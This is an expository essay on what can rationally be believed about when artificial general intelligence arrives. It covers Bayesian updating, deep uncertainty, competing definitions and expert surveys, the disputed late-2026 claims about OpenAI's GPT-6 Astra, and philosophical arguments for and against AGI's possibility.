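# Rational belief about the arrival of AGI under deep uncertainty

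## The claims at issue and what makes a belief about them rational

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do almost any cognitive task as well as capable humans. Informed people hold firm and incompatible views on whether anyone has built it, will build it soon or could ever build it. Researchers have no accepted theory of intelligence from which to work out the answer. The dispute therefore raises a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief: what can a person rationally believe about the arrival of AGI while the science is unsettled?

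Opinions in late 2026 differ on whether AGI has already arrived and, if not, how soon it will. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, thinks AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra, released on 3 September 2026. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared outright that AGI has arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects it in two to three years, whereas earlier in 2026 he expected it in three to five (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

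Other predicted dates are much later. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The computer scientist Peter Denning argues in his book *Turing's Mistake* that machines will not reach human-level intelligence on the present path, and perhaps not on any. The publisher's announcement of this view is titled *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*.

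### Five claims that people run together

Some of these people contradict each other less than they seem to, because they are talking about different things. At least five claims are in play:

- AGI is physically possible: no law of nature rules it out.
- AGI is feasible: people could build it with resources and knowledge that they could actually obtain.
- AGI will arrive some day, where "arrival" means the first time a system meets a stated definition of AGI.
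- AGI will arrive by a given date.
- AGI has already arrived.

As long as the definition stays fixed, each claim implies the one above it. If AGI is already here, it will certainly have arrived by 2035; if it arrives by 2035, it arrives some day; and so on up to physical possibility. Probability can therefore only stay level or fall as one goes down the list, and it can fall a long way. Suppose someone reasons as follows (the figures are invented):

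| Claim | Chance, if the claim above it is true | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | – | 95% |
| Feasible | 80% | 76% |
| Arrives some day | 90% | 68% |
| Arrives by the end of 2035 | 40% | 27% |
| Has already arrived | 10% | 3% |

This person is nearly sure that AGI is possible, thinks it will probably happen, puts the odds against its arrival by 2035 at more than two to one, and thinks Huang is almost certainly wrong. These beliefs are consistent, because the probability falls from one claim to the next for different reasons. A design can be physically possible but too intricate for anyone to find. People who could build AGI might never do so because governments forbid it or funders lose interest. Even if AGI does arrive, it could take a century.

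Sorting the public positions this way shows how often people use an argument for one claim to support another. Huang asserts that AGI is already here, and Hassabis gives a date. Denning argues that AGI is not feasible because computation needs encoded data, and tacit knowledge (what people know how to do but cannot put into words) is hard to encode. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the term refers to no particular imminent technology. That is a reason to distrust near dates, but it doesn't bear on whether AGI is physically possible. If 2029 ends without AGI, Hassabis will have been wrong about the date, but this will only slightly support Denning's position. Conversely, a good argument that minds are physical systems would help to show that AGI is possible, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2029.

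A single system that plainly met the definition would establish all five claims at once, but no amount of waiting can refute the claim that AGI will arrive some day. A person who is confident that AGI will never arrive therefore cannot rely on its absence so far, and needs a premise about what intelligence requires or what people will choose to build. A person who is confident of a date needs premises of the same sort, plus one about speed.

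### Credence, evidence and Bayes' rule

There are two ways of holding a view about any of these claims. Outright belief is simply taking a claim to be true. A credence is a degree of confidence in it, which one can write as a probability between 0 and 1, as in the table. (Philosophers disagree about how high a credence must be before it justifies outright belief, and about whether any height is enough.) Evidence for a claim is information that one would expect more strongly if the claim were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, gives the size of the change in credence that a piece of evidence calls for:

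P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

H is the claim and E is the evidence. P(H) is the prior, the credence before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the credence after it. The remaining terms are the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Hassabis has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 can derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Let H be the claim that AGI arrives by the end of 2029, and suppose that someone starts with a credence of 20% in H. They think the chance that some system will pass the test by the end of 2027 is 60% if H is true and 20% if H is false. If a system passes by then, their new credence is 0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.28, or about 43%.

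If 2027 ends and no system has passed, the same numbers give 0.08 / 0.72, or about 11%. Anyone who would count a pass as evidence for H has to count the lack of one as evidence against it. Believers break this rule if they dismiss every failure as a delay. Deniers break it too if they treat each failure as proof of a missing ingredient but, when a system succeeds, say the task never needed intelligence. A credence of exactly 0 is worse, since multiplying zero by anything leaves zero, and no evidence could then persuade a person who starts there that AGI had arrived. Similarly, no evidence could lower a credence that starts at 1.

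The weak spot is the source of the 60% and the 20%. Doctors can look up how often a medical screening test is positive in patients with and without the disease, but nobody has such records for the Einstein test. A second person might think that deriving relativity takes only a long mathematical search, which a quite narrow system could do, and so put the chance of a pass at 50% even if AGI is not near. With the same 20% prior and the same news, that person ends at 23%, and neither person has broken Bayes' rule. Sarma and colleagues describe roughly this kind of disagreement in practice, where people with similar training who work in the same organizations and see the same data often come to very different conclusions about timelines. A rational credence must therefore obey Bayes' rule and also rest on a prior and likelihoods for which the person can give reasons.

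### Why being right is not the test

Whether a belief is rational depends on how well it fits the evidence the person had at the time, not on whether it turns out to be true. If a bag holds 99 white balls and one black one, a person who expects to draw white is reasoning well, even if they then draw the black ball. Now suppose that somebody dreamed in 2015 that AGI would arrive in March 2029, and it does. The dreamer was right but had no more reason to think so than anybody else did.

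Outcomes still matter, but only when many claims are judged together. A person is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match the results, so that about 70% of the claims to which they give 70% come true. A good forecaster must also give rain a higher probability on wet days than on dry ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

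Even the modest check is mostly missing for AGI because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to calibrate. The arrival of AGI is a single event, and a single event barely separates moderate forecasts. If AGI arrives by 2030, that outcome will favor a forecast of 60% over one of 30% by only a factor of two. But somebody who had said 0.1% would have given the outcome one six-hundredth of the probability that the 60% forecaster gave it, which would be strong evidence that something was wrong with their method. The outcome can therefore count most heavily against people with extreme forecasts. Until it is known, they also need the strongest grounds, because there is so little else by which to check them.

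### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished risk from uncertainty. In cases of risk, we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fire insurance. In cases of uncertainty, nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique", as when a merchant brings out a product unlike any before it.

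Knight did not rule out talk of probabilities under uncertainty. He observed that people put their opinions into the form of odds anyway, and that when a case stands alone, it makes no difference to their conduct whether the odds are measurable. But they have no way to find out whether the odds are any good, and Knight thought that the confidence people feel is largely independent of the real value of their judgment. He saw one partial remedy, which is to group a given person's judgments and look for some constancy in them, even where the events themselves cannot be grouped. This is very close to calibration, and Knight expected it to work only "within narrow limits".

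Later researchers, many of them concerned with public policy, extended the idea to long-range planning under the name of deep uncertainty. In the definition that the American research organization RAND uses, RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, any of several things: the right model of how a system works, the probabilities to put on its key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. The trouble with models is the least familiar of these, and the rail tunnel under the English Channel is a good illustration. Most of the studies that forecast its traffic left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry operators would make in response. Twenty years after the opening in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than the forecasters had predicted. Sharper probabilities inside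 those models would not have helped, because the thing that mattered was outside them. (Disagreement about the value of outcomes is different again. It makes it hard to decide what to do about AGI, but it has no bearing on whether AGI will arrive.)

The AGI question fits this description closely. First, there is no agreed model. Musser records Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, arguing that a system that masters language can take on an open-ended set of tasks, so AGI arrived with the early large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, replies that a truly intelligent system would learn far better from far less reading. Denning thinks that human knowledge depends on having a body. The three would draw different conclusions from the same impressive AI system because they disagree about what its performance indicates. In effect,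 they would use different likelihoods in Bayes' rule.

Prediction can still be useful without a theory. Engineers built and improved steam engines for decades before anyone worked out thermodynamics, and an investor of the time could have learned something useful by tracking how much coal each new engine burned. Sarma and colleagues think that some inputs to AGI forecasts are informative in the same way, including the growth of computing power and the regular improvement of AI systems with scale. But without a theory, we can't be sure that a trend leads to AGI rather than to something impressive that falls short of it.

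AGI also has no earlier instance that everyone accepts. Evolution produced general intelligence in humans, but people did not set out to build it, and one case would not yield a frequency. To get a frequency from history, one has to decide which other inventions or predictions are comparable, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

AGI "famously lacks a precise meaning", as Hanna and Bender put it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), drawing on work by Paolo and colleagues, reports that most papers on AGI do not define "general purpose". People can therefore examine the same finished system and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and any probability of its arrival depends on which definition the speaker has in mind.

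Loose definitions do not explain all the variation in survey forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that the survey median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the median from a survey a year before, and that the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Some of this may have been sensible updating, since OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. But Sarma and colleagues also report that framing the question differently can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. That is harder to justify, because respondents who based their dates on a settled model of AI progress would not change them by a decade over a change in wording.

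Their own advice is to stop arguing over precise probabilities and use forecasts as scenarios, the way defense planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how likely each one is. This is probably good advice for a government, but following it still requires beliefs about probability. The planners are to prepare for scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging", and calling a scenario plausible means giving it a rough credence. Anyone who leaves "AGI by 2029" or "no AGI this century" off the list has made a judgment about its probability and can be asked for the reasons.

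The question is how much confidence the evidence permits in each of the five claims. It applies equally to Huang's view that AGI has "already" arrived and Denning's that it will "perhaps never" arrive.

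## How the definition of AGI changes the probability

Huang and Denning could both be right. If Huang means a system that does most computer work better than people, and Denning means one with the tacit knowledge people get from having bodies, then AGI may already exist in Huang's sense but remain out of reach in Denning's. Changing the definition can therefore change the probability of AGI a lot before anyone weighs the evidence about AI.

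### Three definitions in use

OpenAI's charter, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Tom Davidson's 2021 report on AGI timing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defines it as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses a third definition, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives in detail. LEAP regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments.

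| | OpenAI's charter | Davidson | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Most economically valuable work | Virtually any cognitive task | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Human standard | "Humans" | Any human | 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance |
| Cost limit | None | The cost of a human | Five times the cost of a human |
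| Must be on the market | No | No | Yes |

None of these definitions is simply a stricter version of another. A system that is very bad at law could still do "most" valuable work, but it would fail LEAP's test, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that could do every office job but no physical work would pass LEAP's test. It might fail OpenAI's, which includes physical work, depending on how much of the economy's value comes from jobs like plumbing and nursing. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward.

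Even the cost limits affect the date, so a forecaster who was certain of everything else about AI would still need a separate date for each definition. If a job costs $100 when a person does it and $300 when a machine does it equally well, the machine meets LEAP's limit but not Davidson's. If, for illustration, running costs halved every year, a system that just met LEAP's limit would meet Davidson's about two years and four months later.

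### A forecast of a vote

LEAP's question also specifies who decides whether AGI exists. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the date if this happens. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and 75% of 2065 or earlier.

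Those dates assume that the vote happens this century, and the experts give a 20% chance that it doesn't. Multiplying by the remaining 80% gives a probability of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Reading 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not puts their forecast seven or eight years too early.

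The probability that AGI exists can also differ from the probability that a majority agrees it does. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that a system meeting the definition will exist by 2040. They give a 75% chance that most panelists will have said so by then if it does exist, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Their probability for the vote is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 33%. The two probabilities would differ more if they expected a long argument over whether some impressive system qualified, and the events of September 2026 make such an argument easy to imagine.

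*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a confusion of this kind. An earlier question asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the description of AI progress, but the write-up presented their answers as probabilities of rapid progress. Someone who felt sure that 45% of the panel would choose "rapid" should answer 45%, even though they would see almost no chance of a majority choosing it. The LEAP team has since corrected the wording.

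The AGI question is also ambiguous. A footnote to the results sets a higher bar than the main definition, describing the milestone as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In a profession of 100,000 people, about 10,000 are at or above the 90th percentile, but only one is the best. Panelists who used the footnote's version therefore had reason to give later dates than those who used the main definition.

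Definitions account for only part of the spread in forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Their definition includes robotics, which makes it harder to meet, but leaves out long projects and original science, which makes it easier, so one can't say in advance whether it should yield earlier or later dates than LEAP's. Even groups that used the Metaculus definition disagreed with each other. In 2022, superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048, while in 2023 Samotsvety, a forecasting group with more interest in AI, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030.

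### Every task, or every occupation

To isolate the effect of wording, a survey would ideally present two descriptions of the same event to similar groups of people at the same time. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys researchers who publish at the top AI conferences, has come close to doing this three times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would adopt them, and both excluded jobs such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage.

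| Survey | Respondents | Every task: 50% chance by | Every occupation: 50% chance by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

(The 2138 is a conversion: *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the figure as 122 years from the survey.)

The forecasts are in the wrong order. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The chance of full automation by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of high-level machine intelligence. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but two large groups drawn from the same population should not differ by 69 years on the same event.

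Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they list several candidates. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Before answering the question about occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. They may also have thought more about physical work or, despite the instructions, about adoption.

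Disruption probably can't explain much of the gap. The 2023 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and linear interpolation suggests about 30% by 2037. They gave full automation only 10% by 2037. For disruption alone to lower 30% to 10%, they would have to think there was about a two-thirds chance of a serious disruption to science within 14 years. The gap seems more likely to arise because picturing an actual surgeon brings to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

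Another change of wording had a smaller effect. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how likely a milestone was by certain years, and the other half in what years it would reach certain probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group reached even odds in about 2057, 34 years out, and the second in about 2040, 17 years out. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the later 2024 survey and has "sooner than we thought" in its title, so the dates have probably moved again.

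Even the question framing that produced the later date in 2023 gave an earlier date than the combined forecast from 2022, so wording alone does not explain why the dates moved. But a median from such a survey is too imprecise to distinguish between, say, 2045 and 2055.

### Whether AGI arrived in September 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI began. Huang's "AGI has arrived" followed within days. It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, and the first had cited the popularity of AI agents. AGI can arrive only once under any one definition, so either Huang changed his standard or the second declaration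 did not report a new arrival.

The AGI Society, a research association, pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, test or threshold. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) therefore compared the evidence on Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Nilsson's employment test and Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Another is a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Many of these tests had not been run on Astra, and the Society found no test that researchers generally accept.

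The available results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without human scores on the same tests, we can't tell from these percentages how Astra compares with a professional. But they do suggest why people reached opposite verdicts, since whether such a system meets a definition of AGI depends heavily on whether the definition uses the word "most" or "every".

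Brockman also cited ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goal the player has to discover without instructions. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, tested Astra through two harnesses, meaning the software that presents the games to the model and returns its moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives Astra's best scores as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other.

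OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same two features tripled an earlier model's score. The complaint seems reasonable up to a point, since a human player doesn't lose their train of thought after every move. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage under the standard conditions. More testing would not settle this disagreement, because it is about whether the system is the model alone or also includes the memory its maker built for it.

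The higher score is evidence that matters under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which is the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines, but with the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. However, the games have fixed rules and closed goals. ARC Prize had said in advance that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and afterwards it said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". By mid-November, its leaderboard showed 100% for GPT-6.2 and more than 97% for models from Google and Anthropic, so anyone who treats the score as sufficient has to accept that at least three companies have built AGI.

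Definitions of AGI also differ on which systems count. Around the time of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says a stronger, unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. The AGI Society observes that Astra cannot necessarily do alone what several systems can do together. Davidson's definition allows for more than one program, so the unreleased model would count towards it, but LEAP's covers only a single system on the market, which would exclude that model.

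### The argument that AGI was already here

Some academics had reached Huang's conclusion earlier, and they stated the standard they used. In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's article for their university, they reason that individual humans have general intelligence, yet every human makes mistakes and none is competent at everything, so general intelligence cannot require perfection or universal mastery. It requires breadth across many domains and depth within them, and they argue that language models show both. Judges in one Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and leading models perform at the level of olympiad medalists and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields. They acknowledge that the models have not made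 revolutionary discoveries, but note that hardly any people have either.

In passages that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, Chen and colleagues observe that we don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, and argue that we should treat machines the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments there that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible input, could behave just as well without being intelligent. How a system came to produce its answers is therefore relevant evidence of whether it is intelligent, and we have different evidence about this for people than for computers.

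Maudlin's objection is good if AGI means having a certain sort of mind, but it doesn't apply to the definitions in OpenAI's charter and LEAP, which are only about performance. A look-up table that outperformed professionals in every office job, at an acceptable price, would be AGI by LEAP's definition.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI means. They say it has always meant flexible competence that holds up in new situations, which good scores on known tests do not establish. They describe an experiment in which language models often agreed with human evaluators about which news sources were reliable, but gave confident verdicts where the humans withheld judgment for lack of evidence. Their evidence from mathematics now looks weaker. They played down proofs by language models as recombinations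 of known techniques on isolated and sometimes obscure problems, but by July 2026, according to OpenAI, its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in graph theory. The worry about reliability doesn't depend on that example, though, and it would be hard to employ a professional who was brilliant on most days and confidently wrong on others.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that the essay changes its standard. It first defines AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later dismisses the demand for bodily skills as a bias towards humans, even though its own definition refers to humans. The word "almost" may allow for this exclusion. But the essay's conclusion is then about something weaker than the AGI whose arrival Davidson and the Forecasting Research Institute were trying to date.

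A graded scale removes some of the conflict. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes one from Google DeepMind, whose researchers judged as recently as 2025 that AI had reached "emerging" but not "competent" AGI. "Expert" AGI, two levels above "emerging", requires performance at the 90th percentile of humans, which is also LEAP's standard. Someone could agree with Chen and colleagues about the lower levels and with the LEAP experts that "expert" AGI is probably decades away.

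### Whether a vague belief is empty

Faced with all this, one might conclude that a belief about AGI has no content. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age reports. Rebecca Johnson does not believe that Astra is AGI because there is no definition stable enough to judge it by. (That is a reason to withhold judgment. It would be an equally bad basis for asserting that Astra is *not* AGI.)

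The conclusion is too strong, because vagueness only causes serious problems in borderline cases. "Bald" has no exact boundary either, but a man who expects to be bald by 60 can still be wrong. Nobody thinks a pocket calculator is AGI, and "AGI had not arrived by 1990" is true on every definition in this section. If machines still can't do most office jobs at the end of the century, "AGI will arrive by 2100" is false on nearly all of them.

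Late 2026 is near the boundary. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expects that Astra will fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. Huang could accept every such failure and still say that AGI has arrived, having never said what would count against it. Likewise, a critic can reject every success without naming a result that would be enough. Either claim has almost no content unless the speaker defines AGI.

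### A credence for each definition

Giving a separate credence for each definition of AGI is mostly enough, and it would end many disputes. But the credences also have to be consistent with each other. If one definition implies another, the stricter one can't have the higher probability. The AI Impacts results suggest that people easily break this rule when they see one question at a time.

Evidence about whether one definition will be met also affects the probability that others will be. Suppose someone gives a loose definition a 50% chance of being met by 2035 and a strict one a 20% chance, and any system that meets the strict definition also meets the loose one. If they learn only that a system will meet the loose definition by then, their probability for the strict one should rise to 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%. When neither definition implies the other, as with OpenAI's and LEAP's, the two probabilities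 aren't enough to calculate the change. The person also needs a view on how likely one definition is to be met if the other is.

What one should not do is average the credences and call the result the probability of AGI. Here are two invented people, and their chances that a system will meet each of three definitions by the end of 2030:

| Definition | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Broad competence at the level of an ordinary person | 95% | 45% |
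| 90th-percentile performance in every office occupation | 25% | 42% |
| Every task, including physical work | 5% | 38% |
| Average | 42% | 42% |

Ana and Ben would both answer "42%" in a survey, but for different reasons. Ana thinks that the first milestone has practically been reached and that robots able to do any job are very unlikely by 2030. Ben doubts that even the first milestone will be reached by then, but thinks that if it is, the rest will follow almost at once. They would give a government opposite advice about whether to prepare for the automation of physical work.

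Ana could also raise her average from 42% to 63% without learning anything about AI, if she decided that the first definition was the most natural and gave it 60% of the weight, with 20% for each of the others. Such an average has one proper use, which is to estimate the chance that someone else's claim about AGI will come true when it's unclear what they mean by the term. The weights then represent guesses about the speaker's meaning, and asking the speaker is the quickest way to improve them.

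## Arguments that AGI is possible and arguments that it is impossible

A sound proof that no machine could ever do human-level work would settle every forecast of AGI, whatever the trends in computing. Several people think they have such a proof, though others think the existence of human beings is enough to refute these arguments.

### The brain, evolution and simulation

The simplest argument for the possibility of AGI is that general intelligence already exists. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, and people use it to do all the cognitive work that the definitions of AGI mention. If the brain does this through physical processes alone, no law of nature prevents a physical system from having general intelligence.

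The existence of the human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, but little else. Physicists knew for decades that the sun runs on nuclear fusion without being able to build a fusion power station. The brain is slightly better evidence of feasibility than the sun, because it is small and uses little energy. General intelligence evidently doesn't need an enormous machine or a vast supply of energy, so if people can't build it, the likely reason is that they can't find the design.

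The philosopher David Chalmers goes further. To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly the same behavior, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues as follows:

1. The brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.
2. We will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. An emulated brain would be human-level AI.
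4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, and Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war could destroy the chip factories, or governments could ban the research. The argument is therefore about what people will be able to build, and whether they will build it is a further question. Chalmers doesn't count every obstacle as a defeater, since the conclusion would then be that AGI will arrive unless something stops it, which is true of anything. (The line is blurry for shortages of resources, as he admits. If an emulation needed more electricity than the world could generate, AGI by this route would not be feasible, whichever side of the line one put the shortage on.)

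Premise 2 is the feasibility claim, and the support for it is thin. Chalmers appeals to progress in biology and computing, and to the idea that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as we like. The strongest version of that idea is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. Under this principle, a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If the brain is such a system, a computer could simulate it, and the simulation would presumably respond to questions as intelligently as the person would.

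Landgrebe and Smith (2026) point out in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that the principle behind this simulation argument is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They add that the simulation would have to start from the exact state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. An ordinary computer may also lack the memory to run it, since describing n quantum particles with two states each can take 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Deutsch's universal machine is a quantum computer, which avoids writing out all the numbers but would still need a working part for every particle. So even if the principle is true, the argument falls far short of showing that the simulation is feasible.

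Chalmers's argument needs much less than this, because behavior presumably does not depend on every particle. But nobody knows how much less. If a record of which neurons connect and how strongly they affect each other is enough, the job is hard but imaginable. If the chemistry inside each cell matters, it could be out of reach for a very long time.

Even a successful copy of a human brain might not meet a given definition of AGI. Chalmers counts a system as human-level if it is at least as intelligent as an average human. LEAP's standard covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and no single person comes close to it. To meet it, developers would have to emulate a good lawyer, a good accountant and so on, and sell them as one system.

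Chalmers's other argument starts from evolution:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical and nonmiraculous means.
2. If evolution could do that, we can produce human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Evolution bears more directly on feasibility, because it produced intelligence without understanding it. Engineers have some foresight, which evolution lacked. However, evolution had billions of years and an immense number of organisms to work with, and Chalmers allows that it may have needed enormous luck or a history too complicated to duplicate.

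Evolution's success on Earth doesn't rule out the possibility that it was lucky. Even if only one planet in a billion billion produced intelligent life, everyone who wondered how hard it was would live on one of those planets and see that evolution had succeeded there. A partial answer is that engineers only have to repeat the steps that made brains intelligent. An unlikely origin of the first cell would make no difference to AI, but an unlikely step from apes to humans might.

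Chalmers accepts both arguments, yet in 2010 his credence in human-level AI before 2100 was only "somewhere over one-half", and he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He evidently learned little from the arguments about when it would arrive. Both arguments also assume that the brain works mechanically, so someone who thinks that a nonphysical mind steers the brain can reject their first premise. Chalmers sees little evidence for that view but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

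### What an impossibility argument has to rule out

An argument that rules out only an exact copy of a human mind does not show that AGI is impossible as OpenAI and LEAP define it, since both definitions concern the work a system can do. If an argument against AGI would also rule out something AI has already done, the argument is flawed.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is a useful test case because it was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled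 ahead near the end, so this was not the work of a machine alone. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. For any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system could prove G, it would contradict itself. Since the system is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true.

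The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought this refuted the idea that minds are machines. He argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that a machine follows definite rules, so the mathematical truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system. That system has a G, which the machine cannot produce as true but which a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see is true. If engineers add G as a new axiom, they have built a different machine, with a new G of its own. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument at length.

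The best reply is that a person can know that G is true only if they know that the system is consistent, as Raatikainen explains in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*. We do know this for simple arithmetic. For the strongest systems of set theory, the main evidence is that nobody has found a contradiction so far, and there may be systems so complicated that people would have no idea whether they are consistent. According to Krajewski (2020), Gödel's results do imply that we cannot prove our own consistency.

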